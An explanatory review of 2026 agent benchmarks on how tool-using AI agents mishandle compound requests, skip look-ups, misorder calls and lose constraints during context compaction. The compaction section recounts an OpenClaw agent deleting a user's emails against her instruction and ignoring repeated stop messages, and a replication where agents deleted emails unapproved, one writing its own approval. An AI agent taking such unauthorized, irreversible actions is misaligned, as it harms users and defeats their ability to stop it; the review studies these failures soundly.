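Newer models seem to mishandle a stated need more often than they ignore it. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 website tasks. A language model playing one of 44 users put each task into that user's words and answered the agent's questions. Average task completion fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the users' versions. GPT-6 Astra's fell from 68% to 43%.

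The benchmark assigns one main cause to each run that scored lower than the original instruction did:

| Main cause | Share of these runs |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user said but got something wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never mentioned the requirement | 17.1% |
| The user asked the agent to stop for a review or a draft | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped before the final step on its own | 9.7% |
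| The agent ignored something the user said | 2.1% |

The last figure understates how often agents leave work out, because an agent that stops on its own before submitting a form has also left out an action the user wanted. Together, the last two rows make up about 12% of the runs. The third row is hardly the agents' fault, since the grader failed them for doing what the user asked.

Part of a request can also be lost before the model starts work. When an agent has hundreds of tools, software often selects a few to show the model, and it may leave out one that the request needs. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (2026) compares several ways of making this selection. In one check, the agent completed all 21 tasks for which the selection included every necessary tool, but only 2 of the 39 for which it did not. Some of this difference may arise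 because requests that need few tools are probably easier to carry out, as well as easier to select tools for. But an agent that isn't shown a cancellation tool is unlikely to cancel an order, even if it understands the request.

### The same request in other words

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much an agent's success depends on how a request is phrased. A language model rewrote requests in different styles, such as formal, casual, wordy or indirect. Automatic checks rejected any version that changed the facts or asked for something else, so the correct outcome stayed the same.

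On 90 email tasks from the WorkBench benchmark, GPT-5.6-terra succeeded 90.7% of the time with the original wording. Formal wording lowered its success rate by 12.2 percentage points and indirect wording by 10.7, but the agent failed in different ways under the two wordings.

With formal wording, the agent made no tool calls in 12.2% of tasks, up from 0.4%. This increase accounts for nearly all of the drop in successful tasks. Unwanted changes to the mailbox and other data fell from 8.9% to 4.8% of tasks, so a tester who looked only for harmful actions would have seen an improvement.

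When requests were worded indirectly, the agent failed to make any tool call in only 1.5% of tasks, which was not a statistically significant increase. But its calls matched the correct ones less closely, because some were wrong or missing.

A grammatical analysis of the rewrites suggests why. Formal versions usually kept the original verb but often moved it into a subordinate clause, as in "I am writing to ask whether you would be able to send my order to my new address." Indirect versions often removed the verb, as in "I've moved, and my order still has the old address on it." The agent has to recognize that both sentences call for action, but with the second it also has to work out which action the customer wants.

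Indirect wording was the more consistent problem. On ToolTalk, a benchmark of longer conversations, it lowered the success rate of all three models tested by 14 to 22 points. Formal wording clearly hurt GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.4-mini there, but not Kimi K2.6. Shortening the requests, which should have made no difference, also lowered GPT-5.6-terra's success rate on ToolTalk by 9 points, so some of the effect there may come from rewriting the requests at all, whatever the style. The rise from 0.4% to 12.2% comes from one model on one set of tasks. Even so, a shop that writes all its test requests in one plain style will miss some omissions (required actions that the agent never took).

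### When to ask, report a problem or seek confirmation

Sometimes an agent can't work out the right requirements from the message, however carefully it reads. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent platform. In 23.7% of the sessions on which two automated judges agreed, what the user wrote didn't fully match what they wanted.

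Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, distinguish three situations in which an agent should contact the user. Their benchmark has 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as a shop and an email service. To solve a task, the agent must reach the right end state and ask every question that the task requires. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score:

| Situation | What the agent should do | Example in the shop | Claude Opus 4.7's success |
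|---|---|---|---|
| Several readings are possible | Ask which one the user means | The customer has three orders, so "my other order" is ambiguous | 50.0% |
| The request is impossible as stated | Say so and ask for an alternative | No green jacket costs $80 or less | 61.8% |
| The user has set a condition for approval | Ask before going ahead | "Check with me if the price has gone up" | 60.8% |
| Two or three of these at once | All that apply | | 35.7% |

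The last figure is close to the product rule's prediction, which is about 31% if each pairing is equally common.

These results come from an agent that writes short programs to call the apps. When Claude called the tools one at a time instead, its overall success rate fell from 48.6% to 27.3%. Newer models may do better with either method.

Most of the difficulty lies in getting information from the user. GPT-5.5 solved 42% of the tasks under normal conditions. It solved 78% when the prompt included the user's answers from the start, and 13% when the user refused to answer.

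Some agents never noticed that anything was missing. Others noticed but made up an answer, or asked a question too vague to be useful. Some asked good questions but forgot an earlier requirement once they had the reply, or asked several questions at once and applied an answer to the wrong one.

Unlike *AppWorld-UL*, *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) penalizes extra questions. It tests assistants for car drivers, who have good reason not to want needless ones. When a request is ambiguous, the assistant must first look up relevant information, such as the driver's stored preferences, and ask only if the request is still unclear. Other tasks make a request impossible by removing a tool, one of its arguments or part of its output, and the assistant must say that it can't be done.

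| Model | Ordinary requests | Ambiguous requests | Impossible requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% (80%) | 58% (46%) | 59% (48%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 74% (61%) | 56% (42%) | 74% (57%) |
| GPT-5 | 76% (66%) | 46% (36%) | 74% (60%) |

The first number is the success rate for a single attempt, and the number in brackets is the share of tasks solved in all three attempts. Claude was the best of the three on ordinary requests and the worst on impossible ones, so a good score on one doesn't imply a good score on the other. About 90% of the GPT-5 failures on ambiguous requests that Kirmayr and colleagues analysed were premature actions, in which the model guessed or asked the driver before looking up what it could. The simulated driver made mistakes in a few percent of GPT-5's runs, so the true success rates may be slightly higher.

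### If the green jacket costs $95

Suppose the shop's only green jacket costs $95. The customer's limit is $80, so the agent can't make the swap as requested.

An agent might relax a constraint without asking the user. In half of the *HoosierHelp* conversations, no service matches the user's first choice, but the user will accept an alternative if the agent asks. All seven models did worse on these conversations. GPT-5.4 fell from 73% to 56%, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 85% to 38%. In one case, a user wanted tax help near home on a Friday between 12:30 and 2:30. When the search found nothing, the agent dropped the time, widened the search to a whole county and recommended an office there. The user would have accepted an office in another town during the same hours, but the agent never asked.

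The shop allows only one item change per order. If the agent guesses and switches the customer to a cheaper blue jacket, it can't switch to the green one when the customer later agrees to pay $95. The agent should ask the customer before changing the jacket.

The other three actions need separate decisions:

- **Address change:** This should go ahead. The customer has moved and will want it whatever happens to the jacket. It leaves the order open for a later swap, and waiting risks a delivery to the old address.
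- **Cancellation:** This should normally go ahead too, since nothing in the message links it to the jacket. But the agent can't undo it, so it should first look at what the order contains. If there is another jacket in it, the customer may want to keep it now that the green one is too expensive.
- **Summary email:** This should wait. The customer asked for it "once all that is done", and the swap is still undecided. If the customer gives up on the swap, the agent can send the email and state that the jacket is unchanged.

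The agent already needs the customer's explicit approval before any change, so it can ask about the jacket in the same message. If the customer approves the address change and the cancellation but wants to think about the jacket, the agent can make those two changes.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies a similar choice, in which several tasks compete for one person's attention and an agent can keep working while it waits for a reply. Asking at once can be more worthwhile when the agent has other work that doesn't depend on the answer. In the shop, too, the agent should raise the problem as soon as it sees the price.

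### Asking too often or guessing too often

A simple rule captures the trade-off. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose answering a question takes the customer one minute and the agent's best guess is wrong 10% of the time. If a wrong guess takes five minutes to fix, guessing adds half a minute on average, so the agent should guess. If the fix takes an hour, the average rises to six minutes, and the agent should ask. An agent should therefore ask more readily about the jacket than about the layout of the summary email. The rule is weakest when the agent hasn't noticed an ambiguity, because it then in effect sets p, the chance of a wrong guess, to zero.

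*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes REVOIR, a method that simulates the benefit of acting after the user answers a question and compares it with the benefit of acting now. On one benchmark, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did slightly better than an agent that always asked. When users could correct the result afterwards, REVOIR often calculated that a question wasn't worth asking.

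Making agents ask more questions does not necessarily help. In one version of the *PersonaCUABench* test, GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, and its task completion on the users' versions of the requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. In the main experiment, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

Zhang and colleagues found much larger benefits from asking. Their simulated users have limited patience, and each question uses up some of it. On shop tasks adapted from τ²-bench, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 50% of the time without asking and 68% when it could ask. On WebShop, where the agent mainly searches for a product, the gain was only 2 points.

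The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues put a mismatch, such as a missing or mistaken detail, into every request, so the agent usually had something useful to ask about. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents lost most of their points on requirements that the user had already stated. Asking a question also does little for an agent that then handles the answer badly.

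## How agents skip prerequisites and act in the wrong order

An agent that has understood every requirement can still fail, because some steps only work after others. There are three ways to get this wrong:

| Error | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| A prerequisite never happens | The agent cancels the second order without looking at what is in it |
| The right calls come in the wrong order | The agent swaps the jacket, then tries to change the address |
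| Dependent calls go out together | The agent sends the cancellation and the summary email in one reply, so it writes the email before it knows the refund |

### Skipped look-ups

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, measured how often the first two errors occur. Their software turns written procedures, such as a shop's policy or an airline's cabin-safety manual, into automatic checks on an agent's trace. A check can require a call, forbid one, or require one call to come before another. They ran six smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-36B, five times on each of 285 tasks, and sorted the 10,895 failed checks by cause:

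| Cause | Share of failed checks |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| The agent never made the call that an ordering rule refers to | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| The agent took none of several permitted options | 1% |

Missing required calls accounted for 76% of the failures, and wrong order alone accounted for 2%. Missing calls were the most common cause of failure for every model and in all six domains.

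Agents left out look-ups more often than any other kind of call. In the shop, they failed to fetch an item's details 615 times and an order's details 357 times. In a company's purchasing department, they failed to check the inventory 449 times. Skipping look-ups also led to many of the forbidden calls. Agents wrongly ordered new equipment 178 times, and the manual requires a stock check before any such order. An agent that skips one look-up can therefore fail two checks, one for the missing look-up and one for the purchase it would have prevented.

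In one shop task, a customer wants to exchange an item in an order and pay the difference by card, but the order can no longer be changed. In all five attempts, Qwen3.6-36B looked up the customer, the order, both items and the product, and then correctly changed nothing. Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-8B read the order and immediately tried to modify it, also in all five attempts.

Anand and colleagues also counted how often an agent changed something before looking anything up. For the five models they compared, this happened in 35% to 66% of attempts on the cabin-safety tasks, but in at most 8% on the shop tasks. The low shop figure doesn't show that agents looked up everything they needed. Gemma4-8B never made a change before its first look-up on the shop tasks, yet it failed the exchange every time because it had read the order but not the items. A useful check therefore has to specify the look-ups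 that each change needs.

### Whether order is easy for agents

The 2% understates how often agents have trouble with order, because a check counts as misordered only if the agent made both calls. If the agent skipped the first call, the same ordering rule fails under another heading. Of the ordering rules that agents broke, 2,006 (about 89%) failed because a call was missing and 250 because the calls came in the wrong order.

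This is expected when the prerequisite is a look-up. If an agent orders a monitor without checking the inventory and the purchase goes through, it has no reason to check afterwards, because the check mattered only for the purchase. An agent can do both steps in the wrong order only if it would carry out the prerequisite anyway. In the shop example, the customer asks for both the address change and the swap, so the agent will probably attempt both, and their order determines the outcome. The 2% figure is a poor guide to requests like this.

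The percentages also count failed checks, so a single mistake can be counted more than once. In one cabin-safety task, the agent must notify the captain about an unruly passenger, and must do so before trying to calm the passenger and before filing a report. An agent that never notifies the captain can fail three checks. The percentages leave out the checks that agents passed, so they are not error rates.

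### Newer models also act too early

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on its own benchmark, SafeActBench, which has 656 cases. In a typical case, the agent must find a charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and check that it qualifies for a refund before refunding it. A program reads the trace and fails any run in which the agent acts before it has seen the required facts, even if the refund was correct.

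On tasks with a single action, agents acted before gathering all the required evidence in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted. When agents gathered all the evidence first, nine of the ten configurations (a model combined with a harness) succeeded at least 93% of the time. When the right outcome was to do nothing, agents stopped before completing the required investigation in 22% to 63% of cases.

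Agents seem to be better at judging whether an action follows the rules than at following the rules themselves. GLM-5.2 was right 98% of the time when it only had to allow, block or postpone a proposed action, but it succeeded on 32% of single-action tasks when it had to investigate and act by itself with the same harness.

SafeActBench also includes tasks with several actions. Some of these tasks are chains, where the actions must follow one fixed sequence, and others are graphs, where some actions are independent of each other, as in the shop example.

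| Model, with its maker's harness | Success on chains | Success on graphs | Chains: reached an action with a requirement unresolved | Chains: left the work incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 66% | 36% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 64% | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65% | 59% | 25% | 21% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 60% | 54% | 24% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | 12% | 34% | 80% | 33% |

The last two columns overlap because one run can show both problems. Skipped prerequisites are still common in some of the best models of 2026, though the strict grading gives lower scores than checking only the end state would.

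An agent that makes the look-up may still not use the result. In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues removed one decisive record from each of 43 single-action cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash and GLM-5.2 still acted about half the time. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted, it called the tool that should have returned the record, although not necessarily before acting. A check that only confirms the look-up took place could pass a run in which the look-up found nothing.

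The evidence must also be about the right object. If the agent in the shop sees that the first order is pending, it still doesn't know whether the second one is.

Reducing premature action can cause agents to never act at all. When GLM-5.2 ran in a different harness, it failed 29% of single-action cases by acting too early, down from 66%. But it failed 37% of them by never acting, up from 1%, and its success rate hardly changed.

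### The right calls in the wrong order

The laptop order that went to Houston instead of New York, described by Hu and colleagues in *Trajectory2Gym*, is a case of true misordering. The customer wanted changes to a laptop order and a watch order, including a new delivery address. That address appeared in an order record the agent had already read, while the customer's profile contained a different one. The agent therefore had to take the address from the right place and use it before an item change closed the laptop order. Three models with 8 billion parameters tried this:

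| Agent | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simia Tau-SFT | Saw the right address, but kept consulting the profile and then handed the customer to a human | Neither order changed |
| MUA-RL-8B | Had the right address, but edited the laptop first | The shop's software rejected the address change |
| Hu and colleagues' model | Got the customer's approval, changed the address, then edited the laptop and the watch | Success |

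MUA-RL-8B's first edit would have passed any check on a single call, because the order was pending, the tool was the right one and the customer wanted the edit. But the edit changed the order's status from "pending" to "pending (item modified)", which made the next call fail. When the agent saw the error, no available call could put the right address on the order. By contrast, an agent that skips a look-up can still correct itself until it makes the change.

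The first action can also block a request the customer hasn't made yet. In another run, Simia submitted an exchange, and the customer then asked to return an item instead. The order's new status didn't allow a return.

Small models may make these errors partly because their training includes few examples of long tasks whose steps depend on each other. Of the 34,772 recorded interactions that Hu and colleagues could use as training data, 41% gave the model at most two decisions to learn from, and only 10% contained a usable decision made after an error.

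### Chains and growing numbers of tools

Some ordering constraints are much easier to notice than others. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, compared requests whose calls are independent with requests in which each call uses the result of an earlier one. For example, the agent may have to find a city's hotels before it can fetch the details of one. They also rewrote the independent requests in indirect language, such as "hotels with good record" instead of an instruction to sort by review score. The table shows how often six of the ten models called exactly the right tools:

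| Model | Independent calls | Chained calls | Independent calls, indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 84.6% | 81.9% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 80.7% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% | 82.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.7% | 69.3% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6% | 58.3% | 13.5% |

Nine of the ten models scored 1 to 12 percentage points lower on chained calls. All ten scored 39 to 66 points lower when requests were worded indirectly. Working out which calls a request needs was therefore much harder for them than handling dependencies between calls. With indirect wording, Claude 3.7 found 55% of the required tools on average but rarely found all of them.

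However, the chains in *TRAJECT-Bench* are easy to recognize. A tool that returns hotel details needs a hotel's ID, which only the earlier search supplies, so an agent can tell from the tool's description that another call must come first. In the shop, the swap uses no value from the address change, so an agent can't infer the order from the arguments.

Every model's success rate also fell as the number of required tools grew from three to more than ten, with the steepest drop between three and five. Claude 4 and DeepSeek held up best, while o4-mini and Kimi K2 did very badly beyond seven. He and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is going from short to medium-length tasks. But part of the early drop comes from multiplying the success rates of individual calls. If an agent gets each call right 90% of the time, its overall success rate falls by 14 percentage points from three calls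 to five, by 11 from five to seven, and by 9 from seven to nine.

### Carrying values from one call to the next

In a chain of calls, the agent must also pass the right values from one call to the next. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) isolates this skill with a test generator called FuncBenchGen. The agent receives a list of functions with meaningless names such as "func_yep", a few known values and a target value to find. Each function takes certain types of input and produces one output. The agent never sees the full graph of dependencies, so it has to use the types to work out which function can feed which.

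Every value is a three-digit number. A function returns the correct number only if all its inputs are correct. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number and no error message, so a single mistake can make every later result wrong.

| Model | 5 required calls | 10 required calls | 20 required calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

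If all calls were equally hard and failures were independent, GPT-5's results would imply a per-call success rate of about 94% with five calls and 91% with ten or twenty.

Maekawa and colleagues found that difficulty depends on the depth of the graph as well as the number of calls. Depth is how many calls must follow one another. With ten required functions, GPT-5 succeeded in almost 90% of tasks at a depth of 1, where one final function combines the results of nine independent ones, but in less than 30% at middle depths. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better again when the functions formed nearly a single line, possibly because they had fewer branches to track. Depth matters much more in these tests than chaining does in *TRAJECT-Bench*, where meaningful tool names help the model find the sequence.

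Between 67% and 81% of each model's errors came from calling a function before the one that supplies its input, which is also the most common kind of error in *MANTRA*. Most of the remaining errors were wrong values. In one run, GPT-5 obtained the correct value with its fifth call, but its ninth call used the output of an irrelevant function instead. The models almost never called a function that didn't exist or supplied the wrong number of inputs.

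Irrelevant functions did the most harm when their types matched those of the functions the model needed. An agent could make a similar mistake in the shop, where the refund, the price difference and the gift card's balance are all dollar amounts and the summary email has to state the right ones.

Maekawa and colleagues changed the functions so that each one returned its result together with a list of all the values found so far. Although the list contained no new information, it raised GPT-5's success rate on tasks with five required calls from 62.5% to 81.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. A developer can add such a list with a small piece of code around the existing tools. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may benefit less.

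When a value is missing, every later step that needs it fails too. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a customer wants to book a flight, get the invoice and then contact support about the booking. Simia looked up the fare using city names, but the tool accepts only airport codes. It offered to look for nearby airports but never did, so it had no flight to book. When the customer asked for the invoice and for support, it could only prompt them for a booking number that didn't exist. Hu and colleagues' model also used city names at first, but then looked up the two codes, booked the flight and used the resulting booking number for both remaining steps.

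### Sending several calls at once

A model can put several tool calls into one reply. The harness can run them at the same time and return the results together. This is faster, but the model has to fill in every argument before it sees any results.

Two calls can safely run together if neither depends on the other, directly or through a third call. The four actions in the shop form six pairs, and the ordering constraints rule out four of those pairs. The remaining two pair the cancellation with either the address change or the swap.

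Suppose the address change takes 2 seconds, the swap 3, the cancellation 4 and the email 1. Run one after another, they take 10 seconds. If the cancellation runs alongside the first two, they take 6. Sending all four at once would take only 4 seconds, but the swap might reach the order before the address change does, and the agent would have to write the email without knowing the refund.

An agent that assumes a dependency where there is none therefore wastes up to 4 seconds, while one that overlooks a real dependency saves 2 seconds but may send a jacket to the wrong address. If correcting that error takes an hour, ignoring a possible dependency saves time on average only when the chance of the error is below 2 in 3,600, or 1 in 1,800. The risk is much smaller with look-ups, because the agent can repeat them.

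In *TPS-Bench*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this choice on 200 requests that combine jobs such as checking a calendar, searching the web and planning a route. The results below are for the harder half of the benchmark. A round is one reply that includes tool calls. A language model judged what share of the subtasks the agent completed.

| Model | Rounds of calls | Time | Subtasks completed |
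|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 35.0 | 218 s | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | 343 s | 62% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.1 | 226 s | 57% |
| Kimi K2 | 19.7 | 217 s | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 77 s | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 1.05 | 171 s | 29% |

QwQ-32B is the clearest example of the third error. It usually sent all its calls in one round, even when some needed the results of others. But more rounds don't always lead to better results, since DeepSeek-R1 completed more than Kimi K2 in a third as many rounds. The models also differ in ability and speed, so the table can't show the effect of scheduling alone.

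In a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues changed only the schedule, making the models call one tool at a time. GLM-4.5's completion rate rose from 63.1% to 71.8%. DeepSeek-R1 took 17% longer, 424 seconds instead of 362. They attribute the better results to fewer mistakes about dependencies. But GLM-4.5 already worked mostly one call at a time, so some of its gain may come from the extra reasoning between calls.

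They also trained a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 tasks, rewarding it for completing subtasks and for running calls in parallel. Its completion rate rose from 27% to 33% and its average time fell from 42 to 36 seconds, so speed and reliability can improve together. But the model also became much better at selecting tools, which may explain part of the gain.

In *PeakBench*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) separately measure two skills that *TPS-Bench* measures together, finding the dependencies between calls and deciding when to start each call. They established the true dependencies in 300 workflows by running the calls in different orders and recording what broke. Eight models then tried to work out the dependencies from the request and the tool descriptions. GPT-5 did best, with a dependency graph that needed an average of 0.42 corrections per workflow, compared with 0.67 for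 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.14 for GPT-4.1. Each missed dependency could lead a model to send two calls together when one should wait for the other.

For the second skill, the models received the correct dependencies and had to choose starting times on a computer with limited memory and processing power. The overload score reflects how far a schedule exceeds the computer's capacity and for how long. For example, using 150% of the memory for two seconds adds 1 to the score.

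| Schedule | Time | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Every call starts as early as its dependencies allow | 8.6 s | 5.9 |
| One call at a time | 15.2 s | 2.9 |
| Best of several simple scheduling programs | 9.1 s | 2.9 |
| Eight models without data on each call's needs | 11.2–13.3 s | 3.5–4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with that data | 9.1 s | 2.9 |

Running calls in parallel saved up to 43% of the time but doubled the overload. Some overload remained even with one call at a time, presumably because some calls are too big for the smallest computer by themselves. Without data on what each call needs, the models added cautious delays and still overloaded the computer more than the simple program did. GPT-5 was the best at finding dependencies but the slowest of the eight at scheduling. With the data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro roughly matched the program on both measures. A developer who already knows the dependencies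 therefore has little reason to leave the timing to the model.

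## How constraints are lost during long tasks

An agent can understand a constraint, obey it for hours and then break it because the text the model receives no longer contains it. That text grows with every tool call, and the model's context window limits its length. Near the limit, most harnesses use compaction, which replaces the working history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue.

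### How compaction works

Compaction usually has three steps:

1. The harness checks the length of the history after each step. Compaction starts when the history reaches a set share of the context window, for example 80% of 128,000 tokens.
2. The harness sends the history to a model, often the same one that runs the agent, followed by an instruction to summarize it.
3. The summary replaces the history, and the agent continues from there. Some harnesses also keep the last few messages word for word.

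The threshold that triggers compaction varies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, which documents its test software, gives a default of 90% of the context window, and AWS's *Compaction* gives 150,000 tokens for Claude models. Compaction is still needed with larger windows because models answer less well as a conversation grows, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* notes.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted histories of about 100,000 tokens into summaries that were on average 182 times shorter. Longer histories produced summaries that were not much longer. With one model and prompt, a history of 10,000 tokens was reduced to 672 tokens, and one of 100,000 to 857.

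The summarization prompt affects which information is kept. Anthropic's default prompt calls for anything that would help the agent make progress, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but doesn't mention constraints. The prompt in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has fixed headings for the goal, constraints and preferences, progress, decisions and next steps.

Suppose compaction happened halfway through the shop request and left this summary: "Address changed, jacket swapped. Next: cancel the second order, then email a summary." The agent could complete all four actions from this, but it wouldn't know that the refund should go on the gift card. It could look up the orders to see what it had already changed, but it couldn't look up the customer's instruction about the refund.

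*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that rules disappear from summaries because the model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules, though not correctly.

A summary can also distort a constraint. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The summary changed this to removing the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. Omissions are more common, and account for about 90% of the failures that Chen and colleagues found.

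### The deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her emails against her instructions (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). Yue had told the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It ran commands to delete every email older than a certain date that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and ended its processes.

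Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue blamed compaction. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which she said the agent "lost my original instruction". Her explanation is plausible, but she hadn't fully worked out the cause. She had earlier deleted instructions that told the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

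A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new orders to stop. Readers cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* told Yue that sending just the word "stop" triggers OpenClaw's built-in stop command. None of her messages in the screenshot was just that word.

If Yue's explanation is right, the agent's weeks of success on the small inbox were no evidence that it would succeed on the large one, because the small inbox never triggered compaction.

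### A controlled version

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The mailbox held 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's prompt. A scripted user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". After that, the user only told the agent to keep going and never approved a deletion.

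| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The 100 sessions branch off from 20 shared histories, each continued with five different phrases. The count of zero deletions without compaction therefore comes from only 20 separate runs, which is too few to rule out an occasional deletion.

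The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because their sessions started from the same summaries and mailboxes and differed only in whether the rule was restated. In 75 of the 100 sessions where it was not restated, the summary had also left the rule out, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37%). In the other 25, the summary had kept the rule, and the agent deleted emails in 2 (8%).

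Restating the rule prevented more than half of the violations, but not all. In one session the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete function in the same reply, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summaries may have contributed. One described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had only asked for suggestions, and restating the rule doesn't correct that description.

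### What affects whether a rule survives

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 rules, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder." They added one rule to the first user message of a long history, compacted the history, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the rule was still there. On average, 17% of the rules survived. The average covers eight methods in three settings, with very different results:

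| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
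| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini kept about half of the rules on average, while the other six methods kept about 6%, even though GPT-5.4-mini's histories were more than twice as long. The chat results are probably too pessimistic, because Wang and colleagues built each chat history from about 128 separate conversations. A model summarizing such a history could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date.

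The length of the history and the position of the rule both matter. For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt, these were the survival rates in the tool-use setting:

| Position of the rule | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

In histories of only 10,000 tokens, survival reached about 90%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a rule's distance from the summarizing instruction, which comes at the end. Halving the history brings an early rule much closer to that instruction but hardly moves a late one, which is already close. This is a problem for compound requests, since users tend to state their constraints at the start.

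Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive. With the same model and prompt, starting the rule with "This is an important constraint:" raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%. Repeating a rule also helped, with most of the gain coming from the first ten repetitions.

When a rule disappears from the summary, it loses nearly all its effect. Wang and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b respond freely, with tools, in situations where six of the rules applied:

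| What the model received | Responses that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 28% |
| Full history with the rule | 73% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 32% |
| Summary, with the rule added after it | 99.7% |

The second row shows that a long history makes agents follow a rule less reliably, even without compaction. They followed a rule more reliably when it came right after a short summary than when the same rule was in the full history.

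### Constraints in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues found a much higher survival rate. They took 44 recorded sessions of people working with a coding agent and used a language model to extract 269 constraints that still applied when compaction happened. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or 75.5% according to a second judge from a different model family.

The losses depended strongly on the type of constraint:

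| Type | Example | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | "Add this button" | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | "Pause for review between phases" | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | "Don't touch this file" | 36.8% |

Summaries omitted prohibitions and rules on method about six times as often as they omitted specifications of what to build. An agent can often recover a specification from the files it has written, but those files rarely show what it was supposed to leave alone.

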